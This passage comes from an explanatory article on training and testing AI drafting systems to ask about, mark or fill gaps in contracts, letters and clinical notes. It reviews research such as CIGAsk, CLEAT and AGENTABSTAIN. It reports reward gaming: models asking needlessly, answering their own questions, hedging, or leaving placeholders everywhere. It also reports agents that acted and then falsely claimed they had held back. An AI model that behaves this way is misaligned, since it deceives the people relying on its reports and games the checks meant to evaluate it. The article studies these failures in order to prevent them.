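3. Show each passage from which somebody deleted a mark, and ask whether the detail was irrelevant or unknown.
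4. List the high-stakes values that never had a mark, each with the words that support it. Anything without support becomes a placeholder.
5. Check that values which depend on each other agree, such as the sale date and the registration deadline.
6. Save the system's first draft, the notes people gave it, the final version and the record of gaps.

For the car contract, the first step stops the release if the price is still open. The third restores the flag on the date of sale if the seller has deleted it to tidy up the page. The fourth would show the seller that the only support for that date is a sentence about the pick-up.

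Some documents should go out with blanks, such as a contract with a line for the mileage at handover. The software can turn the mark for such a gap into an ordinary blank line once somebody has confirmed that the parties will fill it in by hand. It shouldn't do this automatically for every mark left at the deadline, because a blank line after "Price" lets whoever signs last write in a number.

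## Training a model to hand back the right gaps

A release check has less to do if the drafting model leaves the right gaps open. Developers can ask for this in the prompt, but the model may not comply. The small clinical model that Fatehi and colleagues fine-tuned never wrote "Not documented", despite instructions in its prompt to do so. Developers can also train the behaviour into the model, but they have to work against habits it learned in ordinary training.

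### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Suppose a test asks for the price in the car contract and marks each answer right or wrong. A guess of $475 might earn a point, but "[price: seller to supply]" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of marking a blank is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers compare and tune models on such benchmarks, so a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

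Human ratings can have a similar effect. Developers often show people two replies to the same message and train the model towards the preferred one. If one reply is a finished contract and the other is a question about the price, the contract looks more helpful, because the question only becomes useful once the user answers it, which happens after the rating. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models ask so rarely.

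### A score that makes a blank worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a different marking scheme. The test states a confidence target *t* and gives

- 1 point for a right answer,
- 0 points for "I don't know",
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can then expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, one that is 90% sure breaks even, and one that is 80% sure can expect to lose a point. A target of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong marking. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

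A builder can calculate the penalty from the costs of a gap. Filling in the right price for the car saves the $2 cost of asking, and filling in a wrong price costs $250.50 more than asking. Dividing $250.50 by $2 gives a penalty of about 125, which corresponds to a target of 99.2%, the threshold from the earlier cost comparison.

The scheme leaves out much of what matters in drafting. The model can only answer or say "I don't know", with no separate score for asking a question or leaving a placeholder. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues set aside cases where the model answers correctly but has misread what the user wanted.

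### Training on a stated target

Training a model with this score turned out to be hard. Wu and colleagues varied the target during training and stated it in the prompt, but their model guessed about as often at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each question, GRPO has the model write several answers, then makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. It also divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

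That division can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and the other two abstain. With a penalty of 9, the scores are −9, −9, 0 and 0, with an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the adjusted scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, but the adjusted scores are the same, so the model learns the same thing from this group at both targets. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and those were rare.

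He and colleagues removed the division, but a few questions with very high penalties could then dominate the training, so they gradually shrank all the scores at high targets as training went on. This doesn't change when answering is the better choice, because it multiplies every score for a question by the same positive number.

With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. These figures are averages over eight benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, and the model would have scored better by never answering. Gaps in a draft are often more like those factual questions than like mathematics problems,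 because a model can't work out by reasoning a price that nobody supplied.

A simpler option is to keep the penalty fixed and give some credit for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit could cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

### Examples of asking and not asking

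The most direct way to teach a model to ask a good question is to collect requests, pair each with the right response, and train the model to imitate those responses. The right response might be a question about the price for one request and a finished contract for another.

Results from training on examples vary a lot. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions, but at that stage neither model asked any questions in the main test. In *Asking What Matters*, the software study, training on 3,000 examples raised the share of solved tasks only from 22.4% to 24.2%. The model often asked stock questions or asked about details already in the task description. But in *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether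 to ask from 65.7% to 77.5%, higher than any other method they compared with their own.

Training on examples of good questions is probably worthwhile as a first stage. The examples show what form a good question takes, but not how much worse the draft would have been if the model hadn't asked it.

### Judging a reply by how the conversation ends

Zhang and colleagues changed what the preferences measure. Their method lets the conversation run on before anybody judges the first reply:

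1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to each question.
3. The model gives each of them a final answer.
4. Each of the seven first replies gets a score, which is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
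6. The developers train the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

Suppose five people ask who won a football championship, and three mean American football while two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all five, so it is the better reply. If all five mean American football, both replies satisfy everyone, and the tie is broken in favor of the direct answer.

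Here are the F1 scores for Llama 3 8B, now an old model. F1 measures how well the answers matched what the different users wanted.

| Training | How often it asks | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Never | 24.8 |
| Examples of questions | Always | 31.5 |
| Questions ranked by a model trained on single-reply ratings | Always | 30.9 |
| Questions ranked by the final answer | Always | 36.5 |
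| Free to ask or answer, ranked by the final answer | 57% of the time | 29.1 |

Ranking by final answers improved the models' clarifying questions here, and ranking by single replies didn't, which supports the suspicion about raters. But the method taught models much less about when to ask than about what to ask. The highest-scoring model asked every time. When the researchers let a Llama 2 model choose whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often.

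Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Always asking raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning. The simulated user saw the right answer before replying, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, subtler clues could have remained.

CollabLLM, a related method, also rewards a reply for what happens in later turns. Huang and colleagues report that their method scored higher than CollabLLM on all six measures they compared.

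### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and how to ask

Preference training compares replies that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model holds new conversations as it improves, and a reward reinforces the behavior that worked. Real people can't take part in thousands of practice conversations, so another language model plays the user.

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, gives separate credit for the decision to ask and for the question itself. Training works like this:

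1. The model receives a request and may think, ask up to three questions, or answer. GPT-4o plays a user who knows what the request means.
2. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the right answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The question earns 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio, within fixed limits.
3. The decision to ask earns a bonus or a penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.
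4. The final answer earns a score for how closely it matches the right one.
5. The model repeats the conversation five times, and GRPO strengthens the better attempts. The credit from step 2 goes to the words of the question, and the rest goes to the whole conversation.

In one example, the user asks for an operating loss carryforward from a table that covers two years. The model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user replies "as of December 31, 2019". If this reply raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 60% (invented figures), the reward for the question is 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33. When the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request, so the reward is about zero.

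The reward for the decision is:

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward encourages asking, because the right decision scores 0.6 more than the wrong one on an ambiguous request but only 0.3 more on a clear one. The reward for the decision and the credit for the question are both necessary. On a set of questions about financial tables, the full method asked about 87% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for the decision, it asked about only 17%. Without the credit for the question, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model in training scored its own questions in place of the frozen copy, it asked about only 23%.

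CIGAsk still over-asks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also asked about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about needed no question. With the same method, a Gemma model asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, so builders should expect to measure over-asking again for every base model.

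### CLEAT: comparing the same task with and without a question

CIGAsk rewards a question for making the right answer more likely, but it requires someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. CLEAT (Huang et al., October 2026) needs no such labels because it measures whether asking improved the result.

The method trains two things together: the agent that does the task, and a small controller that predicts what each question is worth.

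1. At some point in a task, a fixed component lists things the agent could ask about.
2. The controller picks a promising one. The method usually adds a second, chosen without the controller's predictions, in case the controller is undervaluing it.
3. The agent finishes the task several times after asking each question, and several times when left to continue on its own. The simulated user's goal stays the same throughout.
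4. The value of a question is the average result after asking it minus the average result without it.
5. The controller learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from how each attempt compared with continuing on its own.
6. The cycle repeats, because a question can become more or less useful as the agent improves.

In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is positive. Suppose contracts score 0.60 on average when drafted without a question, 0.85 after asking the price, and 0.60 after asking why the seller is selling. Asking the price raises the score by 0.25, while asking the reason doesn't change it. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking the price has a value of 0.20 and asking the reason has a value of -0.05, so the controller won't ask for the reason.

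CLEAT, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, correctly judged whether to ask a question in 83.95% of cases on IN3, a set of complete and incomplete requests. The next-best method, training on examples, reached 77.47%, although its results varied by about five points across three runs. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of the paper's tests, but some of the margins were under a point. Stopping the controller's training early lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points, which suggests that the value of a question changes as the agent learns.

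Recognizing that a request is missing something is easier than finding everything it is missing. In another test, AskBench, CLEAT settled every required point only 35% of the time on requests with missing information. This matters for drafting because a contract with five gaps needs all five settled or marked.

CLEAT's comparison seems better for drafting, since it gives no credit for facts that don't improve the document. But it takes more computation, and the controller can only pick gaps that the fixed component has listed. Nobody has compared CIGAsk and CLEAT directly.

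### Training for different users

CIGAsk applies the same penalty for an unnecessary question whoever the user is. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the cost in the prompt, so one model can serve users with different amounts of patience. Their reward is

accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (number of words in the answer).

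The model can ask a question, answer directly, or give answers for several readings at once. A question is worth asking if it would raise expected accuracy by more than *α*. The researchers varied both penalties across simulated conversations. For each pair of penalties, they trained the model on the kind of response that did best on average over all readings of a request, so that they wouldn't choose one because of a lucky guess.

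Stating the costs didn't work without training. On one dataset, the untrained model asked more often as the cost of asking rose. After training, it asked less often as the cost rose, and it adjusted smoothly to costs not seen in training. On the financial questions, it asked for clarification on 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones, averaged over costs.

Users also differ in how they like to interact. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, rewarded agents for three things: completing the task, asking questions that take the user little effort, and following the user's stated preferences. On software and web-research tasks, these agents beat strong models, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points and adapted to preferences they hadn't seen in training. A drafting system could use similar rewards to learn that one lawyer wants all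 questions in a single message and another wants placeholders.

### How a model can game the reward

Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, even when it doesn't help anybody. The simplest way for a model to exploit this is to ask a question every time. If the reward measures only the quality of the final document, an extra question doesn't lower it and might raise it, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues. Subtracting a penalty for each question fixes this, provided the training also includes complete requests, where asking can't improve the document enough to offset the penalty.

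A model can also learn to ask whatever the simulated user answers easily. Deng and colleagues' model learned to ask whether the customer had anything to add. *Asking What Matters* rewarded questions the user could answer, which encourages a model to ask about facts the user has already given. A model told that a build fails with exit code 1 could ask which exit code it returns. The researchers therefore checked each set of questions for repeated facts, stock phrasing, answerability and relevance to the task, in that order. A set that failed any check earned nothing. The agent solved 36.8% of tasks with all four checks, 24.4% without the answerability check and 32.0% without the relevance check.

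When Li and colleagues removed the reward for deciding to ask, their model more often wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself, without waiting for the user. A model that did this while drafting a contract would be filling the gap silently. To prevent this, a builder can have the software end the model's turn after a question and penalize any attempt to continue.

If a grader checks only for false statements, a model can score well by hedging. Phrases like "on or about a date in December" and "at the price the parties have agreed" are hard to mark wrong. The model that Berant and colleagues trained could list several answers and let the simulated user pick the right one, and only a per-word penalty discouraged this. A contract can't offer two prices, so the grader should check that each required item has a usable value or an honest placeholder, and give no credit for wording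 that avoids the point.

The safest way for a model to game the reward is to leave placeholders everywhere. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, a model that fills every gap and gets 80% right loses a point per gap on average, so a contract made entirely of placeholders scores higher. A similar failure seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). One model, rewarded only for how well its stated confidence matched its results, ended up with zero accuracy and almost no calibration error. It probably learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which counts as perfect calibration. The remedy for placeholders is to deduct points for each one, and more when the answer was in the supplied material.

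### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated user in CIGAsk has the exact meaning of the request and never stops responding. A real seller may not know what "as-is" means, answer only half of a question, or close the window. The real operators in Tang and colleagues' experiment also left out correcting facts far more often than a simulated user did. A model trained with ideal users will probably ask too much, because every good question in training got a good answer.

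Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. CIGAsk instructs its simulated user to answer only the one thing asked, in under 20 words, and to push back if the question is vague. These rules prevent some gaming, but a real seller who is asked about the sale date might well mention the price too.

Bad answers in training make a model ask less. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose replies were consistent with its intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked about 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. Asking less may be sensible if real users are that unreliable, but otherwise the model has learned to guess because of a fault in the simulator.

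It seems best to train with a mixture of simulated users. Some should say "I don't know", some should misremember, some should answer only the first of three questions, and some should leave after the second question. A builder can set the proportions from a product's records of unanswered and corrected questions. This is a proposal. Neither CIGAsk nor CLEAT has been tested with real users, which both papers list as a limitation.

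### A recipe for drafting

No study has trained a model to choose among all the options for handling a gap in a contract, letter or clinical note. The method below is therefore a proposal, though several of its steps have worked on other tasks.

To make training examples, a builder can take finished documents and the messages, records and notes behind them, remove a fact from the messages, records and notes, and keep the finished document as the answer key. *Asking What Matters* did this with software issues, using a language model to rewrite each one so that it still read naturally, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. The builder has to remove every trace of the fact. If the price is gone but a message still mentions two payments of $237.50, the model can work it out.

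**2. Label each gap by the right response.** The same gap should appear in different circumstances, so that the model can't learn to treat every price alike:

| What the system has | Right response |
|---|---|
| A message in which both parties agree on $475 | Fill it in from the message |
| No price, and the seller is at the screen | Ask |
| No price, and the seller is away | Leave a placeholder |
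| Messages showing that the parties are still haggling | Leave a placeholder |
| One message with $475 and a later one with $450 | Ask, quoting both |
| No price, and the document is an email to arrange the pick-up | Write the email without it |

**3. Complete cases.** The training data should include cases with no gaps, where any question or placeholder is a mistake. Some should look incomplete, such as a car sale contract where nobody mentions delivery but the buyer is going to pick the car up. Berant and colleagues' model and CIGAsk were both trained on a mixture of ambiguous and clear requests. The right proportion of complete cases for drafting is unknown, but a builder could start with the proportion in real requests.

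**4. Varied penalties and severity.** Each training example should state the penalty for asking a question and how bad a wrong value would be, and both should vary across examples. Berant and colleagues showed that a model can learn to respond to a stated penalty for asking. He and colleagues showed the same for a stated confidence target, which serves the same purpose as stating how bad a wrong value would be. Nobody has tested the two together. The builder should check early in training that the model asks less when the penalty is higher, since the training algorithm may be erasing the difference between high and low penalties.

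**5. Scoring the whole document by those costs.** When the gap is the car's price, a supported fill costs nothing, a question $2, a placeholder $3 and a wrong fill $252.50. If the large penalties make training unstable, the builder can divide all the costs in an example by the same number without changing which response is best.

Choices and testimony need different scoring. Suppose the builder removes all discussion of defects from the material for an as-is sale. A model that writes an as-is clause without flagging it would match the answer key, but scoring that as right would teach it to decide for sellers. Unflagged additions like this should count as wrong even when they match, because nothing in the remaining material supports them.

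**6. Training should happen in stages.** The model learns first from examples, then through reinforcement learning with the mixture of simulated users. Measuring a question's value as CLEAT does would take several complete drafts per gap, so the builder may want to do this only for gaps with serious consequences.

Many builders can't retrain the model that writes their drafts, but they can train a small one to use alongside it. In *Asking What Matters*, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the questions and a separate, larger model wrote the code. A drafting product could divide the work similarly, with the small model choosing a response for each gap and ordinary software inserting the placeholders.

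## Testing whether a system hands back the right gaps

After training a model or writing rules around one, a builder still has to test whether the system hands back the right gaps. Counting its questions is not much use, because a system can ask five questions about a car contract and never ask for the price.

### Why counting questions misleads

*LHAW* gave agents tasks with missing details, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 32 more with the tool, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions as Claude.

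The gain per question is the improvement in percentage points divided by the total number of questions. It was 0.07 for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5. A system can do well on this measure by asking only when the benefit is obvious. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question (0.24), but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by less than five points.

### A twin for every case

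Suppose a test contains 50 car contracts with no price, and the system asks for the price in all 50. It may be responding to the missing price, or it may ask every seller for the price regardless. To find out, the builder needs a second version of each case, identical except that the seller adds, "We agreed on $475." The system passes the pair only if it asks for the price when it is missing and writes $475 when the seller has given it.

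A system that always asks or never asks fails every pair. One that asks at random with probability *r* passes an average of *r*(1 − *r*) of the pairs, which is at most a quarter.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, built pairs like this from 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that left out most of the technical detail, and agents received either the summary or the original. Ideally, an agent would ask about every summary and none of the originals. The prompts ranged from a neutral one that allowed questions to a strong one that called questions critical to success.

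| Model | Prompt | Asked about a complete report | Didn't ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Neutral | 30% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Strong | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about roughly 94% of the summaries, but it also asked about nearly all the complete reports. A test without the complete reports would have made it look excellent. Stronger encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better and DeepSeek-V2 much worse. These are old models, but the results are a good reason to repeat a test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

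The main weakness of this test for documents is that it scores whole requests. Each summary lacks many details, and an agent gets credit for asking any question in its first three turns. A seller's contract can lack a price, a date and a decision about defects, and a system that asks only about the date would still get credit despite missing the other two. The coding benchmark can also run the finished program to see whether it works, but a letter can't be tested that way.

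### What to measure for each gap

| Measure | What it counts | How a poor system can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Of the gaps that need a person, the share the system hands back | Hand back everything |
| Precision | Of the gaps the system hands back, the share that need a person | Hand back only the most obvious gap |
| Gain per question | The improvement in the result, divided by the number of questions | Ask very rarely |
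| Wrong silent fills | Unmarked values that are wrong, or that state an act or choice nobody made | Leave placeholders everywhere |
| Unresolved placeholders | Marks that remain in the final document, or that somebody deleted without answering | Guess |

Total cost combines these. With the costs from the earlier comparison of filling, asking and marking, it is

*aQ* + *mP* + *kC* + *LW* + *SU*.

Here the system asks *Q* questions at a cost of *a* each and leaves *P* placeholders that take *m* each to complete. Reviewers correct *C* wrong values at *k* each. Another *W* wrong values survive and cost *L* each, and *U* surviving placeholders cost *S* each. (Flagged assumptions add the time people spend reading them.)

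In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measure the recall and precision of systems' questions on 300 programming and database tasks with 1,131 planted gaps. On the database tasks, 54% of each model's questions were relevant for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 found only 23% of the gaps and Opus 4.6 found 61%. Opus 4.6 solved fewer than 40% of these tasks when it had to ask for missing information, compared with 91% when it had all the information from the start.

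Their precision is the share of questions relevant to some gap, so a system that asks for the price five times gets credit for all five. For a drafting system, it makes more sense to count gaps and to count repeated questions against it.

Many of these gaps became visible only during the work. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A test for a drafting system should therefore include the folder of records it would normally have, since conflicts like the one between the two inspections of flat 12 appear only there.

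### Two systems and two rankings

Suppose a test contains 100 gaps, and 40 of them need a person. System A hands back 80 gaps, including 39 of the 40. System B hands back 30, including 28 of the 40. Assume that the systems fill every missed gap wrongly and that each handback costs $2.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39/40 = 97.5% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Precision | 39/80 = 49% | 28/30 = 93% |
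| Wrong fills | 1 | 12 |
| Total cost if a wrong fill costs $50 | $160 + $50 = $210 | $60 + $600 = $660 |
| Total cost if a wrong fill costs $5 | $160 + $5 = $165 | $60 + $60 = $120 |

Which system is better depends on the costs. They break even when a wrong fill costs about $9.09 ($100/11), so System A is much better for contracts in which a mistake costs $50, and System B is better for emails in which it costs $5.

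Combining recall and precision into one score hides this. Trinh and colleagues use the F1 score, which is 0.65 for A and 0.80 for B no matter how much a wrong fill costs. F1 gives needless handbacks and missed gaps equal weight. If a handback costs $2, that is roughly right only when a wrong fill costs $4, because missing a gap saves the $2 handback, leaving a net cost of $2.

A builder should also compare both systems with the crudest alternatives, such as handing back every gap. Handing back all 100 would cost $200, which is $10 less than A when a wrong fill costs $50. A saves $40 by not handing back 20 gaps, but loses $50 by wrongly filling one of them. A may still be preferable, because the hundredth question would probably annoy people more than the first.

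The comparison also depends on what share of the gaps need a person. Suppose only 10 of 100 do, and both systems handle each kind of gap as before. At $50 per wrong fill, A now costs about $155 and B $170, so A has lost most of its advantage. Test sets usually contain far more gaps than ordinary requests do, so the builder has to reweight the results to match real use.

### The same score from opposite habits

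*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In one task in each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools, and the agent should refuse or ask. Software generated the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each person rated at least 94% of them well designed.

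On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should hold back. The two best models got both versions right in just under 60% of pairs, in very different ways:

| | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

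Opus 4.7 failed about 14 more of every 100 tasks it should have completed than the other model did, but it wrongly went ahead with about 14 fewer of every 100 it should not have acted on. It was therefore the better choice if a wrong action does more harm than an unfinished task, which is usually true of anything that goes out for signature. The two models would look interchangeable if judged only by the paired score.

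Every model struggled with missing and ambiguous details. The best result was 69% of pairs when a required detail was missing and 53% when the request could be read in more than one way. Conflicting evidence was even harder, and the average result was 28%. Newer models may well do better, but builders should still test drafting systems on conflicting sources.

Liu and colleagues checked the agents' actions as well as their final messages, which caught failures they would have missed by reading the messages alone. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, the agents took the action and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, they took no action but didn't clearly tell the user why. A drafting system would make the first mistake if it emailed the contract to Reed Thomas and then told the seller it was still waiting to confirm the date.

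The benchmark has no category for a draft with a marked blank. An agent gets credit for holding back only if it refuses or asks, so one that saved a contract with a placeholder for the price might well fail, even though the placeholder would be the right response if the seller had gone to bed. Each pair also contains only one reason to stop, whereas a contract can have several gaps that need different treatment.

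### Changing the stated cost of a question

*LHAW* started with tasks that agents could complete, or at least make good progress on, and removed one or two details from the instructions. Agents then attempted each version several times. The missing detail was critical if they always failed, benign if they always succeeded, and divergent if the results varied. The researchers also discarded versions that had turned into a different valid task, as when "find users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find users".

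This produced 285 task versions from three existing benchmarks of office work, programming and tool use. On the tool-use tasks, five models averaged 96% with full instructions, 44% with details missing, and 73% with details missing but the option to ask the user.

The researchers then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's time:

| What the prompt stated about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Improvement from asking |
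|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Scores are the average share of each task's checkpoints that the model passed. Without special training, Sonnet 4.5 appropriately asked more questions when the user seemed more available, but the extra questions became much less useful. Compared with describing the user as busy, saying nothing about the user's availability added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, so that change is worthwhile only if one point is worth more than about 35 questions. *LHAW* doesn't assign a value to the user's time, so its results can't settle which prompt is best.

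Labelling a gap benign because agents guess it correctly creates a more serious problem for documents. Even a correct guess about an as-is clause takes the choice away from the seller, so a drafting test has to label gaps that call for a choice or testimony by who is entitled to fill them. The simulated user also knows every missing answer, so the benchmark can't test whether a system leaves a blank when nobody knows the answer yet.

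### Automated graders overlook missing text

Reading thousands of test drafts by hand is expensive, so builders often use another language model as a judge. These judges are poor at detecting what a document leaves out. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and one with a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

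They compared eight kinds of judge, varying whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the answer was yes/no or a score, and whether the judge answered once or eight times. When content had been added or altered, the judges rated the flawed note below the clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When content had been omitted, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

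Asking the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes overall. The yes/no judges with this instruction flagged 40% to 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also about 32% of clean notes. An omission leaves no words for the judge to examine, and the question "is anything missing?" doesn't tell it what to look for.

Detection improved when the judge had a series of specific facts to check:

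1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one.
3. The judge decides separately whether each fact is in the note.
4. If any critical fact is absent, the system flags the note.

This method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A cheaper version combined the listing and checking in one long prompt and let the model reason at greater length. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, but returned only a score, not the missing fact. The best of the eight original judges caught 8.3% with a similar false-alarm rate. Both methods were a large improvement on that, but still missed most omissions.

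Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers also worked badly, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

On 261 notes from real products, both methods had much higher false-alarm rates, 22.4% and 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because a note with suspected errors still counted as clean if none of them met the scribe census's strict standard of proof. Even so, a builder can't copy a threshold from the study and has to set one using the product's own documents.

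When the test's builder has planted the gaps, the list of things to check already exists. For each gap, the judge can answer a closed question, such as whether the draft gives the agreed price, gives another price, marks the price as open, or doesn't mention it. Ordinary code can check the gap record and the placeholders, so the judge is needed mainly for free text, where a system may have avoided stating the price by writing "at the price the parties have agreed".

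Some tests can be scored by a short program instead of a judge. Usman gave models a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, so any specific customer complaint in the output must have been invented. GPT-5.5 invented a mood for the customer in all 20 trials where the form required one, but in the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. When the transcript was present, all four leading models filled every field correctly, so the models that had refused without it weren't simply cautious about everything.

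### A test plan for a drafting product

Before running the test, the builder should ask users how many needless questions they would accept to avoid one wrong value of each kind. In the two-system example, A is better for anyone who would accept more than about four and a half. People probably find this easier than putting a dollar value on a wrong date. The builder should also ask the people an error would harm, such as buyers or patients, and record all the answers so that nobody can choose the numbers later to favour a preferred system. The builder should also agree on the reviewing standard and record it before the test, because changing that standard more than tripled the share of notes counted as faulty in the scribe census.

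**Plant gaps of every class.** For a letter to a landlord about a leak, the pairs might look like this:

| Where the answer is | Version with a gap to hand back | Twin the system can complete |
|---|---|---|
| In a record | The tenancy agreement isn't on file, so nothing gives the landlord's address | The agreement is on file |
| In the text, after some reasoning | "The leak started yesterday," in an undated message | The same message, dated March 4 |
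| In somebody's memory | Nothing about where the water came through | "It came through the bathroom ceiling" |
| In a choice | Nothing about whether the tenant wants compensation | "I only want the repairs done" |
| Nowhere yet | The plumber is coming next week | The plumber's report is attached |

The test should also include several gaps in one document, conflicting records, and details that are vague instead of absent. In *LHAW*, Gemini 3 Flash completed 30% of office tasks when a detail was missing but only 19% when vague words such as "the file" replaced it, perhaps because a missing detail is easier to notice than a phrase that looks like an answer.

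Removing a fact cleanly is difficult. Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from 126 notes, and 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Finished documents can also be unreliable answer keys. All 98 clinician-written notes they checked from two public collections differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered.

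The test should use the product's real templates and output format, and cover each type of document separately. In Usman's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the mood of an online crowd in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. A good result on letters may therefore not carry over to contracts.

System A handed back 39 of the 40 gaps that needed a person, but 40 cases are too few to measure recall precisely. Its true recall could plausibly be as low as 87%, in which case it would miss about five of every 40 such gaps, and its cost at $50 per wrong fill would be roughly $400 instead of $210. Gaps where errors are expensive need the most test cases, even if those gaps are rare in practice.

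**Tests should use real people as well as simulated users.** Simulated users are practical for testing every new version, but they make the system's task too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76, while another group of people scored about 93.

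More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, so a newer simulator may not fix this. The people in the study were also paid to play a role, and somebody with a real leak may be even more impatient. The builder should run a smaller second test with people who need the document and can use their own facts. Some should be able to leave and come back later, so the builder can see what happens to placeholders when people don't answer immediately.

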